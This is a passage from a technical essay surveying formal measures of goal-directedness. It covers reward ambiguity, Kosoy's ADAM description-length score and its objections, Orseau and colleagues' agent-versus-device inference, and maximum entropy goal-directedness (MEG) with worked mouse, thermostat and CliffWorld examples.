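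Moving reward between the possible results of one action also leaves choices unchanged, as long as the average reward stays the same. If a booking gives a window seat or an aisle seat with equal probability, rewards of 1 for each seat lead to the same choices as 101 for the window and −99 for the aisle.

The full set of changes that preserve optimal behaviour is larger still. We can assign any value to each state where the process has not ended, then set the rewards so that an action's expected reward plus the discounted value of the next state equals the current state's assigned value if the action was optimal before, and falls short of it otherwise. Skalse and colleagues proved that the set of all optimal policies determines the reward function up to exactly these changes. The shortfall can be any size, so if the smoker is perfectly rational, abstaining could be slightly worse for him than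 smoking or a thousand times worse, and he would smoke every evening either way.

An agent that makes mistakes can reveal more about its rewards. A *Boltzmann-rational* agent chooses better actions more often, but not always, and a parameter β sets how reliably it does so. If the man smokes on 73 per cent of evenings and β is 1, smoking must be worth 1 more than abstaining. If the observer knows β, the only remaining ambiguity about this kind of agent's rewards comes from potential shaping and from moving rewards between results. If β were 2, the same 73 per cent would imply a difference of 0.5. If β were −1, the man would be a noisy version of the anti-rational planner, and abstaining would be worth more than smoking.

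Much of this ambiguity is harmless if we only want to reproduce optimal behaviour in the same environment, because the same actions are optimal under all the remaining reward functions. It becomes serious when the environment changes. Suppose a new airline gives window seats 90 per cent of the time. If each seat has a reward of 1, the expected reward for a booking is still 1. If the rewards are 101 for a window seat and −99 for the other, it is 81, and if they are swapped, it is −79. Skalse and colleagues proved more generally that, if the reward can depend on where an action leads, reward functions that agree completely in the old environment can assign any expected rewards to the actions whose results have changed. We can therefore have evidence that a system has some goal without knowing which actions would serve that goal in a new environment.

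### Three ways out

Researchers have tried three ways to exclude contrived goals. The first is to penalize complex goals. "Give checkmate" is short, while a contrived goal is about as long as the policy it describes, and Kosoy's reply to Armstrong and Mindermann relies on this difference. The second is to restrict which variables the goal can depend on, as Wentworth and Lorell did by allowing only the final state. Maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), a score of how well an assumed goal predicts a system's decisions, also depends on a choice of variables. The third is to change the circumstances and watch whether the system finds another way to the same outcome, as the travel-booking program did when the airline cancelled its flight.

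## Can description length pick out the agents?

The goal of chess takes only a few words to state, but achieving it against a good opponent takes a lot of knowledge or calculation. A contrived goal has no such gap. Kosoy proposed the Algorithmic Descriptive Agency Measure (ADAM), a score based on this gap, in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023), an overview of her research programme. A policy scores high on ADAM if it does well at a goal that is short to state and that no short program could achieve as well.

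The score of a policy π is

g(π) = max over U and M of [ min K(π′) − K(U, M) ]

U is a computable utility function with values between 0 and 1. M is a universal machine, in effect a programming language, that represents the system's beliefs. M can represent beliefs because the Solomonoff prior favours hypotheses with short programs, and which hypotheses have short programs depends on the language. For example, if a language has a one-word command for the rules of chess, a world that follows those rules is likely from the start.

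To calculate the score, one would:

1. Choose a utility function U and a machine M, as a guess about the system's goal and beliefs.
2. Work out the expected utility of π under M's Solomonoff prior.
3. Find the shortest program for any policy π′ that has at least as much expected utility. Its length is min K(π′), which we can call the *skill term*.
4. Subtract the *goal term* K(U, M), the length of the shortest program that produces both U and M.
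5. Repeat this for every possible U and M, and keep the largest difference.

The skill term is large only if matching π's performance is hard. It leaves out any part of π that doesn't contribute to the goal. If the travel-booking program also draws a complicated border around each itinerary, the border adds to K(π), but a program without the border books travel equally well, so the skill term stays the same. The goal term penalises goals and beliefs that take many bits to state.

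A contrived utility function can't produce a high score. It has to specify what π does after every history, so its goal term is about K(π). The skill term can't exceed K(π), because π does at least as well as itself and is therefore one of the policies in step 3. The skill term minus the goal term is then at most about zero. The same calculation rules out contrived beliefs, such as a dogmatic prior built around π, because M would have to contain a description of π.

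### Three policies with invented bit counts

The bit counts below are invented. The constant policy is "always guess one" from the coin game. Someone filled in the random table of replies to chess positions by tossing a coin a million times. The chess program is strong and stores a lot of learned knowledge. We assume for now that no program shorter than 400,000 bits plays as well.

| Policy | K(π) | Goal considered | Skill term | Goal term | Difference |
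|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 20 | Win money | 20 | 200 | −180 |
| Random table | 1,000,000 | Win at chess | 100 | 5,000 | −4,900 |
| Random table | 1,000,000 | Contrived | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 0 |
| Chess program | 500,000 | Win at chess | 400,000 | 5,000 | 395,000 |
| Chess program | 500,000 | Contrived | 500,000 | 500,000 | 0 |

The constant policy can't score more than about 20 on any goal. It also can't score much below zero, because a trivial goal that values every history equally is always available. That goal takes almost no bits to state, and the simplest possible policy satisfies it.

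The random table is twice as complex as the chess program, but its complexity doesn't help it win. A 100-bit program that always plays the first legal move on a list would win about as often as the table. If the goal instead rewards agreement with the table's first thousand bits, any policy that does as well as the table must contain those bits. But stating the goal also takes about a thousand bits, so the difference is again about zero.

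The chess program scores about 395,000. The other 100,000 bits of its description might be quirks of style that don't affect how often it wins. The contrived goal fits the program's play better, but ADAM selects "win at chess" because the difference is far larger for that goal.

### What is known about the score

Kosoy lists four properties that she considers easy to check:

- The score of a computable policy can't exceed K(π), apart from a constant. She therefore reads it as roughly the number of bits in a policy's description that contribute to its agency.
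- AIXI has an infinite score. For a suitable goal, no computable policy matches its expected utility, so no finite program qualifies in step 3.
- There are computable policies with scores as high as we like, including some where nearly the whole description counts.
- Measuring lengths in a different programming language changes the score by at most a constant.

Legg and Hutter's intelligence measure lacks the last property. With a badly chosen language, even AIXI's prior can be dogmatic. ADAM searches over languages and applies a penalty for each one, so nobody has to pick the right one in advance. The constant could still be hundreds or thousands of bits, so a score of 200 may not differ meaningfully from zero.

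The skill term has a precedent in *Complexity distribution of agent policies* (2013), which defines the difficulty of an environment as the complexity of the simplest optimal policy for it. Kosoy compares policies with the one under study instead of the best possible one, and subtracts the length of the goal's description. The result measures how much a particular system has achieved rather than how hard a task is.

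The definition also inherits a problem from the Solomonoff prior. Some of the prior's hypotheses predict only a finite part of the future. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* explains that this makes expected utility ambiguous, because someone must assign a utility to histories that break off. One interpretation treats the break as a chance that the agent dies.

Kosoy also considers two variants. The variant g′ replaces the skill term with a measure of rarity. Suppose we draw policies at random, with short programs more likely, and a fraction p of them do at least as well as π. The skill term is then log₂(1/p), or 10 bits if one policy in 1,024 does at least as well. The variant g″ uses the same idea but averages over goals and machines instead of keeping the best pair. Neither g nor g″ can be lower than g′ by more than a constant, but nobody has shown whether all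 three always agree up to a constant. Kosoy slightly prefers g because she couldn't show for the other two that, for some policies, nearly the whole description counts.

### Whether agents can arise by chance

The random table's score of about zero is partly a guess, since we tried only three goals and ADAM searches all possible goals. Some other short goal might suit the table. Kosoy conjectures that this almost never happens. If a program generates policies by tossing coins, their average score should be at most the program's length plus a constant. The program that filled in our table might be 100 bits long, so tables like it would score no more than about 100 on average, even though each contains a million bits.

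The conjecture is plausible because a high score would take a lot of luck. For any particular goal, a random table has a 1 in 2^50 chance, or about one in a quadrillion, of being among the best 1 in 2^50 tables. There are many goals to try, but the bits needed to state a goal count against the score, so a table needs b more bits of luck to reach the same score with a goal that takes b bits to state. When the chances are added up over all goals, the probability that any goal gives the table a score k bits higher than the generating program accounts for is at most about 2^(−k).

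This reasoning gives the bound for g′, which measures rarity directly, but not quite for g. A policy can be rare without being complex only if some short program finds a policy that does as well. A short program can't simply search for one, because no program can calculate expected utility under the Solomonoff prior exactly. The simplest successful policy could therefore be much more complex than its rarity suggests.

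The same obstacle affects another open problem, about policies that a machine with n internal states can carry out. Such a policy takes on the order of n·log n bits to describe. With 1,000 states, two observations and two actions, that is about 22,000 bits, so the score can't be much higher. Kosoy asked whether scores ever come close to this limit. A commenter suggested a much lower limit, arguing that a short program could try all the small machines and imitate the best. Kosoy replied that the program would have no way to identify the best machine. She also asked how densely the possible scores are spread, since the known properties allow large gaps between them.

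### The short-optimiser objection

We assumed that no program shorter than 400,000 bits plays chess as well as the strong program, but this is almost certainly false. A program containing the rules of chess and an instruction to search every line of play to the end might be only 5,500 bits long. It would take far longer than the age of the universe to make a move, but K measures a program's length, not its running time. If this program qualifies in step 3, the skill term falls from 400,000 to 5,500, and the strong program's score falls from 395,000 to 500.

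The exhaustive searcher can't score much above 500 either. It pursues checkmate more single-mindedly than any real chess program, yet by ADAM's measure it is about as agentic as a trivial policy.

Another commenter on the agenda turned this into a general argument, using a program that approximates AIXI for some goal by brute force. The program needs a general search procedure, the goal, and a number that sets how thorough the search is. This number can be enormous and still have a short description, because the Ackermann function, which grows faster than any tower of exponentials of fixed height, produces enormous numbers from small ones. If the search procedure takes 500 bits and the goal 5,000, applying the Ackermann function to 1,000 adds only about 10 more, so the whole program is about 5,510 bits long.

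If the goal that gives this program its highest score takes at least 4,500 bits to state, the score is at most 5,510 − 4,500 = 1,010 bits. If that goal is shorter, say 3,000 bits, we can give it to the same search procedure in place of the original goal. The new program has 3,510 bits and should do at least as well at the 3,000-bit goal as the original program, which was pursuing something else. The skill term is then at most 3,510 bits and the score at most 510. The score therefore stays at most about a thousand bits, however thorough the search is.

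The commenter said that this argument is not a proof. The step about giving the search procedure a different goal is an assumption and could fail for some goals. The argument also doesn't cover short programs that eventually stop but run longer than the Ackermann function allows. But it would be strange if ADAM worked only because of such exceptions.

A goal and a prior together already describe a policy, namely "do whatever is best for this goal under this prior". Kosoy originally thought that this made a score based on length alone impossible, because the policy's description would never be much longer than the goal's. She then realised that nobody could run this description as a program, since the Solomonoff prior is uncomputable. High scores under the current definition therefore rely on problems that no computer could solve exactly, given any amount of time. A chess program has a different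 kind of skill, which is doing in seconds what brute force could do eventually.

### Counting computation

Kosoy agreed with the objection. She regards the version based on K as a toy model and expects a realistic version to count computing time as well as length. She had already sketched such a measure, a weighted sum of five quantities: the length of a program, the time and memory needed to run the policy, and the time and memory needed to prepare it beforehand, a step comparable to training. The measure uses the logarithm of running time, so that a brute-force search over n bits, which takes about 2^n steps, adds about as much to the total as storing n bits.

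The score depends heavily on how length and running time are weighted. A common estimate of the number of possible chess games is 10^120, or about 2^400. If each doubling of the running time adds one bit, searching all these games adds only 400 bits to the exhaustive searcher's total, which rises from 5,500 to 5,900. The strong chess program still can't score more than about 900. If each doubling adds 1,000 bits, the search adds 400,000 bits and the strong program's score is back in the hundreds of thousands (ignoring the time it takes to evaluate the goal). Kosoy fixed only the weight on length, so this version doesn't yet determine how agentic a chess program is.

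She would eventually prefer to base the measure on a "frugal universal prior", which would replace the Solomonoff prior and account for limits on computation. Constructing one is an open problem in her agenda.

*Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (Xu and Rivera, 2024) tested a much simpler score, related to ADAM, that a computer can estimate. The score is the probability of arriving at a policy by choosing a random reward function and finding a near-optimal policy for it, divided by the probability of arriving at the same policy by choosing actions at random. In an environment with 10 states and 4 actions, the second probability is 1 in 4^10, or about one in a million. If random reward functions led to the policy once in a thousand tries, the score would be about 1,000.

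The numerator is hard to calculate, so Xu and Rivera trained a classifier to tell the two kinds of policy apart. If the classifier gives a probability of 0.9 that a policy came from a reward function, the score is 0.9/0.1 = 9. They generated 10,000 environments of this size, found optimal policies for half of them and assigned random policies to the rest. The most useful feature was whether the policy stayed put in some state, followed by how many other states it could reach. Policies with high scores stayed put less and reached more states. Combining several features raised accuracy by at most about 4 percentage points, and a small neural network did no better than logistic regression.

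This shows that optimal policies leave statistical traces in small environments, but the traces depend on which reward functions the researchers sampled. The classifier would label a policy whose only goal was to stay where it is as random. ADAM would in principle avoid this mistake because it searches every goal, but it would still give the policy a low score because the policy is so simple.

### Kosoy's reply to Armstrong and Mindermann

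Armstrong and Mindermann concluded that simplicity doesn't identify a person's goal, but Kosoy concludes from ADAM that behaviour can reveal goals, at least for systems that are agentic enough. She disagrees with them about what to minimise. Armstrong and Mindermann looked at the total length of the explanation, which is about the same for a contrived goal and a natural one. ADAM measures how much shorter the goal is than the skill it explains, which for the chess program is 0 bits with the contrived goal and 395,000 with the natural one.

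One reader thought this couldn't work because a short piece of extra code can turn any policy into a contrived reward function, so no policy could be much more complex than its reward function. Kosoy answered that this is true of the contrived function, but other functions may be much shorter than the policy, and ADAM selects those. If no such function exists, the policy has a low score and there is no goal to find.

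ADAM also doesn't require a description of the person's biases, which Armstrong and Mindermann expected to take many bits. The skill term covers only what a policy needs in order to do as well as the person, and that policy doesn't have to repeat the person's mistakes. Mistakes still lower the score, because the skill term is small when someone pursues a goal so badly that a short program could do as well.

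The reply adds an assumption, so it doesn't refute their theorem. ADAM allows only goals that the system is good at achieving, which rules out the anti-rational account of the smoker, on which he wants to abstain and always does the opposite. On that account, no policy does worse than his, so the skill term is close to zero. Rejecting the account seems right, but it depends on assuming that systems tend to achieve what they want, which is a normative assumption in Armstrong and Mindermann's sense.

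ADAM wouldn't necessarily attribute a goal to the smoker. "Always smoke" is a constant policy, so its score is about zero. To find evidence of a goal, we would have to look at more of his behaviour, such as how he gets cigarettes when the shops are closed.

### Whether a policy determines its goal

A high score shows that some short goal explains a system's skill, but several different goals might do so. Different combinations of beliefs and goals can also explain the same choices. A traveller who never insures her luggage may think theft is unlikely or may not mind losing it. If we halve the probability she assigns to theft and double how much she would mind, her choices stay the same. Kosoy therefore suggests trying to recover only the product of probability and utility when both are unknown.

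To isolate the question about goals, she fixed the prior and considered perfectly optimal policies. She conjectured that if the same policy is AIXI for two computable utility functions, the functions must be *locally equivalent*. This means that every history has an opening such that, for all histories that share it, we can turn one function into the other by multiplying by a positive number and adding a constant. The two numbers may differ between openings.

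A commenter named frank r raised two doubts. One was that squaring a utility function between 0 and 1 might lead to the same policy, because it leaves the best outcome unchanged. Kosoy replied that squaring changes how an agent chooses between gambles. An agent choosing between a certain utility of 0.6 and an even chance of 0 or 1 compares 0.6 with 0.5 and takes the certain option. After squaring, it compares 0.36 with 0.5 and takes the gamble.

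The other doubt was that in Go, making some weird position slightly worse than an ordinary loss shouldn't change the winning strategy. Kosoy agreed that this refutes the conjecture as stated. We can take any utility function, find an action that the optimal policy never takes, and set the utility of everything after that action to zero. This only lowers the value of an action the policy already avoids, so the policy is still optimal. But the new function is flat in a region where the old one may have varied, and if it did, multiplying by a positive number can't turn one into the other.

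Kosoy proposed four possible repairs:

- Let utility depend only on what the agent observes and not on its actions.
- Allow only a narrower class called instrumental reward functions.
- Claim only that the two functions agree on histories that the policy can actually produce.
- Require the policy to be optimal even after actions it would never take.

She noted drawbacks to two of them. Agreement on histories that the policy produces may not be enough for an AI meant to pursue a person's goals more capably than the person does, since the AI would reach situations that the person never did. It is also unclear how to extend the requirement of optimality everywhere to agents with finite scores, which include every agent that could exist.

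A commenter then found a counterexample to the first repair. Suppose there are two actions, pressing the left or right button, and two observations, a green or red light. Two utility functions, 1 − 2^(−k) and 1 − 3^(−k), depend only on k, the number of green lights before the first red one. Both increase with every extra green light and reach 1 if the light is green forever. If the prior makes it likely that pressing the left button produces a green light, the best policy for both functions is to press left every time.

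The functions are not locally equivalent. After one, two and three green lights, the first falls short of 1 by 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125, while the second falls short by about 0.333, 0.111 and 0.037. The first shortfall is 1.5, 2.25 and 3.375 times the second, and this factor keeps growing with each green light. So no single factor works for all histories that begin with a given number of green lights, however large that number is.

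The policy in this counterexample, "always press left", is as simple as a policy can be and has a score of about zero. Kosoy never expected such a policy to have a unique goal. Her conjecture was meant for policies with infinite scores, and the repair could still hold if it explicitly required an infinite score. The commenter suspected that it would fail even then, but said that a concrete example would be hard to construct because the policy would have to be uncomputable.

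A helper may not need to know the exact utility function. In her earlier work on the measure, Kosoy said the aim was to produce behaviour that serves a person's goal, whether or not we can identify that goal. She conjectured that if two goals both explain a sufficiently agentic policy well, the best policy for one also does almost as well as possible on the other. A helper that picked the wrong one of these goals would then still serve the person almost as well as possible. Kosoy later said she thought the formal statement of this conjecture was also false, though another version might work.

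## Does assuming a goal help to predict what a system does?

ADAM compares the length of a goal with the length of the skill it explains. Dennett's own criterion was about prediction, and whether a goal helps us predict something depends on what we would use instead. Assuming that a thermostat is trying to keep a room at 20 degrees lets us predict when the heating will come on much better than guessing would, but no better than the rule "heat when it is below 20". Two papers formalise the intentional stance using different baselines. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) compares the goal with a plain rule, while *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024), which introduced MEG, compares it with random guessing.

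### Agents and devices

Orseau and colleagues consider two ways to describe a system. They can describe it as a *device*, which follows a rule that gives the probabilities of its next output for each history of inputs and outputs, or as an *agent*, which has a utility function and mostly chooses the best action for that function. Every system can be described both ways, so they ask how probable each description is, given what the system has done.

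A falling stone is easier to describe as a device, because Newton's laws directly give the parabola it follows, while a goal of reaching the ground would leave that path unexplained. The thermostat is a borderline case, because its rule and its goal are about equally short. The policy network of AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, is easier to describe as an agent. Its description as a device is mostly a long list of apparently arbitrary numbers, while "it wants to win at Go" is short. The network can play at a high level just by reacting to the position on the board, without searching ahead, so a system can count as an agent even if it does no planning. Dennett's *Precis of the intentional stance* (1988) likewise applies the term "intentional system" to anything we can predict and explain by treating it as an agent, "whatever its innards".

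The calculation uses Bayes' rule. The observer starts by giving each kind of description a probability of one half. If A is the probability that the agent descriptions together give to the system's actual outputs, and D is the probability that the device descriptions give to them, then

P(agent | behaviour) = A / (A + D)

The observer needs a prior over utility functions and a model of mistakes to find A. Orseau and colleagues assume that an agent picks a best action with probability 1 − ε and some other action otherwise, and they average over all values of ε from 0 to 1. Suppose a system with four possible moves makes ten in a row, each of which is the only best move towards a blue balloon. Those ten moves have a probability of 1/11 if the system wants to reach the balloon, and about one in a million if it moves at random. If one of the ten moves is wrong, the first probability falls to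 1/330.

In the ideal version, D comes from the Solomonoff prior over all computable rules. This creates a difficulty like the one Armstrong and Mindermann found with simplicity. A general planning program combined with a goal is itself a rule, so the device descriptions include an imitation of every agent. If the planning program takes 500 bits, the agent descriptions can never be ahead by more than about 500 bits. A lead that large is more than enough to classify a system, but the limit depends on the length of the planning program in the observer's programming language, so the size of the lead is a poor guide to how agentic a system is.

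Orseau and colleagues suggest a prior that also penalises rules for taking a long time to run. It would not penalise agent descriptions for the time spent planning, so every system might look like an agent. To compensate, they propose doubling the penalty for goals with long descriptions.

They tested a much simpler version in a gridworld, a maze of squares with four coloured balloons. An agent could have one of four goals, one for each balloon. A device could react only to its own last move and to whatever was in the square ahead, which makes 24 possible situations. The device description also had to learn from the path which move to expect in each situation. It gave each of the four moves a probability of 1/4 in a new situation. If the system had been in that situation once before, it gave the move made that time a probability of 2/5.

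The table shows how well each description predicted six paths. Each score is the negative natural logarithm of the probability of the path under that description, so lower is better. A score lower by 1 means that the path was about 2.7 times as probable under that description.

| Path | Device | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 |
| Goes straight to the magenta balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 |
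| Reaches the blue balloon in 66 steps instead of 36 | 83.5 | 72.0 |
| Turns whenever it meets a wall | 20.1 | 45.6 |
| Heads for one balloon, then changes to another | 64.5 | 30.3 |
| Moves at random for 100 steps | 141.6 | 144.1 |

The direct route to the magenta balloon is about 940 times as probable for an agent as for a device. The roundabout route to the blue balloon is stronger evidence of an agent, at nearly 100,000 to one. Its wasted steps count against an agent, but they are outweighed because the blue balloon is so hard to reach that a device is unlikely to get there by reacting to the squares ahead.

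The results also depend on which descriptions are compared. The agent description scores 30.3 for changing balloons when agents can switch goals. If they must keep one goal throughout, it scores 92.1 and the device description wins. The experiment didn't test whether a goal of avoiding walls would explain the wall-follower's behavior, because "avoid walls" was not one of the four goals.

The random path shows a different problem, which is that the formula can favour a description that predicts badly. It gives a 92 per cent probability that this system is a device, which means only that the device description predicted the path less badly than the other one. Both did worse than guessing at random among four moves, which would score 138.6 over 100 steps.

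Orseau and colleagues call their probability subjective because it depends on the observer's background knowledge. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) goes further and argues that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively.

In *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, Biehl and Virgo (2022) check whether a machine's internal states can stand for beliefs about the hidden part of a decision problem, and whether its actions are optimal given those beliefs and a goal. This test doesn't require comparing predictions with those of a rival description, but a system that pursued its goal imperfectly would fail it.

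### The mouse and the cheese

MacDermott and colleagues explain MEG using the example of a mouse that starts in the middle of a small grid. Cheese is equally likely to be to its left or right. The mouse can tell which side the cheese is on, and it moves left or right.

They describe this with a *causal model*, a graph that shows each variable's direct causes and also gives the result of setting a variable from outside. S is the position of the cheese, D is the direction the mouse takes, and T is whether it gets the cheese. S affects D because the mouse reacts to the cheese, and S and D together determine T. The observer then treats D as a decision and adds a utility function that depends on T, such as +1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it. The utility function is a hypothesis about the mouse, and the observer tests it by checking its predictions against what the mouse does.

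To test whether assuming a goal helps to predict a system, an observer has to know what behaviour to expect from a system with that goal. MacDermott and colleagues consider every level of expected utility that some policy can attain, so that a system can make mistakes and still count as having a goal. For each level, they take the most random policy that attains it (the one with the highest *entropy*).

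Suppose the mouse goes towards the cheese with probability 0.8, so its expected utility is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. A second mouse could get the same utility by always going towards the cheese when it is on the right, but only with probability 0.6 when it is on the left. This mouse has a bias to the right that the goal doesn't explain, and its choices are less random, with an entropy of 0.34 compared with 0.50 for the first mouse. The maximum entropy policy for a utility of 0.6 is therefore to go towards the cheese with probability 0.8 on both sides.

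For a single decision, these policies are exactly the Boltzmann-rational ones, where β sets how reliably the agent chooses better actions. A β of ln 2, or about 0.69, gives a probability of 0.8.

The MEG of a policy π for a utility function U is the accuracy of the best such prediction, minus the accuracy of guessing:

MEG_U(π) = max over π′ of E_π [ Σ ( ln π′(D | Pa_D) − ln(1/n_D) ) ]

π′ ranges over the maximum entropy policies for U, Pa_D stands for the variables that directly affect the decision D, and n_D is the number of options at D. The sum covers all decisions, and E_π is the average over outcomes when the system follows π.

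For the mouse that finds the cheese 80 per cent of the time, the best prediction has an average log probability of 0.8 · ln 0.8 + 0.2 · ln 0.2 = −0.50, while guessing has ln 0.5 = −0.69. The score is the difference, 0.19 nats. A nat is the unit of information for natural logarithms and equals about 1.44 bits. If the mouse always finds the cheese, the best prediction is certain and correct, so its log probability is 0 and the score is 0.69 nats.

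We can read the score as the average evidence each trial provides for the goal over pure chance. Ten trials with the first mouse give about 1.9 nats, or odds of 7 to 1. Ten trials with a mouse that never misses give odds of 1,024 to 1.

The mouse biased to the right also scores 0.19, because its bias doesn't affect how often it gets the cheese. A mouse that always goes right scores zero. Its behaviour is perfectly predictable, but assuming that it wants cheese doesn't help to predict it.

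But a thermostat scores as high as the perfect mouse. Let S be whether the room is cold or warm, D whether the heater is on or off, and T whether the room ends up comfortable. If the heater always comes on when the room is cold and goes off when it is warm, the score is again 0.69. Orseau and colleagues considered the thermostat a borderline case because a simple rule describes it as well as a goal does. MEG doesn't compare the goal with a simple rule, so a high score shows only that the goal predicts better than chance.

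### What the theorems guarantee

Multiplying a utility function by any number except zero, or adding a constant, leaves MEG unchanged, which matters because the units of utility are arbitrary. An older method from inverse reinforcement learning in effect fixes β at 1. For the mouse that always finds the cheese, the method's predictions have an average logarithm of −0.13 when the utilities are +1 and −1, and −0.018 when they are +2 and −2. The mouse would seem more goal-directed only because the utilities were scaled up. MEG uses the best β for each utility function, so doubling the utilities halves β and leaves the predictions the same.

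The multiplier can also be negative, so a mouse that always runs away from the cheese scores 0.69 for the goal of getting it. MEG therefore doesn't exclude the anti-rational planner. MacDermott and colleagues defend the positive score by arguing that consistent failure is as unlikely to be an accident as consistent success. They note that one could instead give a negative score to any policy that does worse than random choice.

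A second theorem sets limits on the score, which is zero for a policy that chooses at random and can't exceed the sum of ln n_D over all decisions, where n_D is the number of options at decision D. A policy reaches the upper limit if it is the only optimal policy or the only worst one. For example, if one of four options is best and the system always chooses it, the score is ln 4 = 1.39. If three are equally good, the fourth is worse, and the system always chooses one of the three, the score is only ln 4 − ln 3 = 0.29, because random choice would succeed three times out of four. The upper limit also grows with the number of decisions, so scores for tasks of different sizes aren't directly comparable.

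The score is also zero for anything the system can't affect. For example, the mouse can't be goal-directed towards the position of the cheese, which is fixed before the mouse moves. All the mouse's policies have the same expected utility for that goal, so assuming the goal is no better for predicting its moves than assuming it chooses at random.

### Unknown and distant goals

An observer may suspect that a content recommender is trying to change its users' preferences, but not know in what way. For such cases, MacDermott and colleagues choose a set of *target variables* and take the highest score over all utility functions that depend on them.

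For systems that follow instructions, the target variables have to include the instruction. Suppose half the customers of the travel-booking program ask for Lisbon and half for Madrid, and all arrive in the city they asked for. If the only target variable is the city of arrival, the program scores zero, because it sends equal numbers to each city. If the customer's request is also a target variable, the program scores the maximum of 0.69 per booking.

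The *pseudo-terminal goals* theorem is about decisions D that affect a distant outcome T only through some nearer variables S. If D gives no further information about T once we know S, then

MEG_T(D) ≤ MEG_S(D)

so the system is at least as goal-directed towards the nearer variables as towards the distant outcome.

The proof turns any utility function for T into one for S. Suppose a program chooses a traveller's ticket (S) and affects whether the traveller arrives on time (T) only through that choice. If 90 per cent of train passengers and 60 per cent of bus passengers arrive on time, a utility of 1 for arriving on time and 0 for arriving late is equivalent to a utility of 0.9 for a train ticket and 0.6 for a bus ticket. Every policy has the same expected utility under both functions, so we can use the nearer goal to make any prediction that we can make from the distant one.

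If a system is goal-directed towards next week's outcomes, it must therefore also be goal-directed towards tomorrow's, so an evaluator doesn't have to wait a week for evidence. But the theorem requires the nearer variables to carry all the relevant information. Suppose the railways are on strike half the time, and the program books a train on normal days and a plane on strike days. It always gets the traveller to Lisbon, but the choice of ticket matters only on strike days, so its score for arrival is half of 0.69, or about 0.35. Its score for the type of ticket is zero, since it books equal numbers of each. The theorem doesn't apply to the type of ticket alone, because the strike affects both the decision and whether a given ticket works. It does apply if the nearer variables include the strike.

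The inequality also holds in only one direction. A system can pursue something tomorrow without caring about next week, and a high score for tomorrow doesn't show which further goal, if any, that pursuit serves. This explains the theorem's name. Under its conditions, a goal the system pursues as a means looks the same from outside as one it pursues for its own sake.

### The CliffWorld experiments

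The mouse makes a single decision. In a *Markov decision process*, an agent makes a series of them, and the probabilities of the next state depend only on the current state and action. MacDermott and colleagues calculate MEG for a known utility function as follows:

1. Choose a starting value for β.
2. Working backwards from the last step, calculate the value of each action in each state, assuming that later choices are also partly random.
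3. Use β to turn these values into a probability for each action, which gives a predicted policy.
4. Compare the expected utility of the predicted policy with that of the actual system. If the system does better, raise β, and if it does worse, lower it.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the two utilities match, then calculate the score.

For the mouse that finds the cheese 80 per cent of the time, the procedure starts at β = 0, which predicts random choice and an expected utility of 0. The mouse attains 0.6, so the procedure raises β until the predicted utility matches, at β = 0.69. It can't settle on the wrong value, because predictive accuracy has only one peak as β varies. If the goal is unknown, a neural network represents the utility function, and the procedure adjusts the network along with β. This search can stop before it finds the best fit, so it gives only a lower bound on the true score.

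They tested both versions in CliffWorld, a grid of 4 by 10 squares. The agent starts at the top left, the goal is at the top right, and a cliff runs along the top row between them. The goal square gives a reward of 10, a cliff square gives −10, and any other square gives −1. At each step, with probability 0.3, wind pushes the agent one extra square up.

In one experiment, they took the optimal policy and made it choose randomly some of the time, at rates from 0.1 to 0.9:

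| Random-error rate | MEG for the known reward | MEG for an unknown goal |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.4 | 26.1 |
| 0.3 | 0.95 | 11.0 |
| 0.5 | 0.20 | 2.9 |
| 0.7 | 0.003 | 0.10 |
| 0.9 | 0.008 | 0.09 |

Both scores fall almost to zero, as they should, because a nearly random policy isn't directed towards any position on the grid. The gap between the columns is more surprising, because at an error rate of 0.1 the network found a utility function that scored more than ten times as high as the reward the policy was built to pursue. The score for a known reward depends on a policy only through its expected utility, which mistakes next to a cliff lower sharply. This may be why a few errors reduced that score so much.

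In the other experiment, the goal region was one to four squares long, and the agent followed an optimal policy for each:

| Goal squares | MEG for the known reward | MEG for an unknown goal |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 |
| 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 |

A larger goal region is easier to reach, so more policies do well and success is weaker evidence that the system was aiming for it. The score for the known reward therefore falls, apart from a small rise at the end. The score for an unknown goal stays high because the optimal policy always goes to the nearest goal squares. A utility function that rewards only those squares fits the policy just as well, and fewer policies do well at it. Similarly, if someone is told to hit anywhere on a dartboard and hits the bullseye every time, we would conclude they were aiming for the bullseye.

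MEG can therefore attribute a narrower goal to a system than the one it was optimising. Both goals lead to the same predictions until something blocks the nearest squares. An agent with the real reward would then go to another goal square, but an agent with the narrower goal would have no reason to.

With a single goal square, the search also fell short of the best possible score, even on a grid of 40 squares. The network averaged 34.3, but the known reward scored 37.8, and the best score over all utility functions can't be lower than that.

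### Why a low score is weak evidence

Xu and Rivera pointed out that Orseau and colleagues tested their method only in small gridworlds, and the evidence for MEG is on a similar scale. MacDermott and colleagues warn that calculating MEG may be intractable when there are many variables. It also requires running different policies in the system's environment. Recordings of what a system did can replace access to its policy, but they can't show what would have happened if it had acted differently. For a recommender with millions of users, running different policies could mean trying other recommenders on those users.

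The score also depends heavily on the choice of target variables. If these include the system's own actions, every deterministic policy gets the maximum score for a utility function contrived to fit it. For this reason, MacDermott and colleagues say that scoring a language model against the text it outputs wouldn't be very insightful. A model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (words or parts of words) that always gives the same 100-token reply to a given prompt would score 100 · ln 50,000, or about 1,082 nats, whether the reply is a careful argument or gibberish. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) uses a different measure, which compares a model's performance on a task with the performance its capabilities would allow.

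An observer can also make the opposite mistake and leave out the variable that matters. If a mouse ignores the cheese and always runs to the warmer side, its score for cheese is zero as long as the warmth is unrelated to where the cheese is. An observer who never measured temperature would find no sign of a goal. How finely the observer divides a variable can also change the score. A high score for well-chosen variables is evidence of a goal, but a low score may only mean that the observer measured the wrong things. MacDermott and colleagues hope to try using a neural network's internal states as the inputs to the utility function, which might help with this problem.

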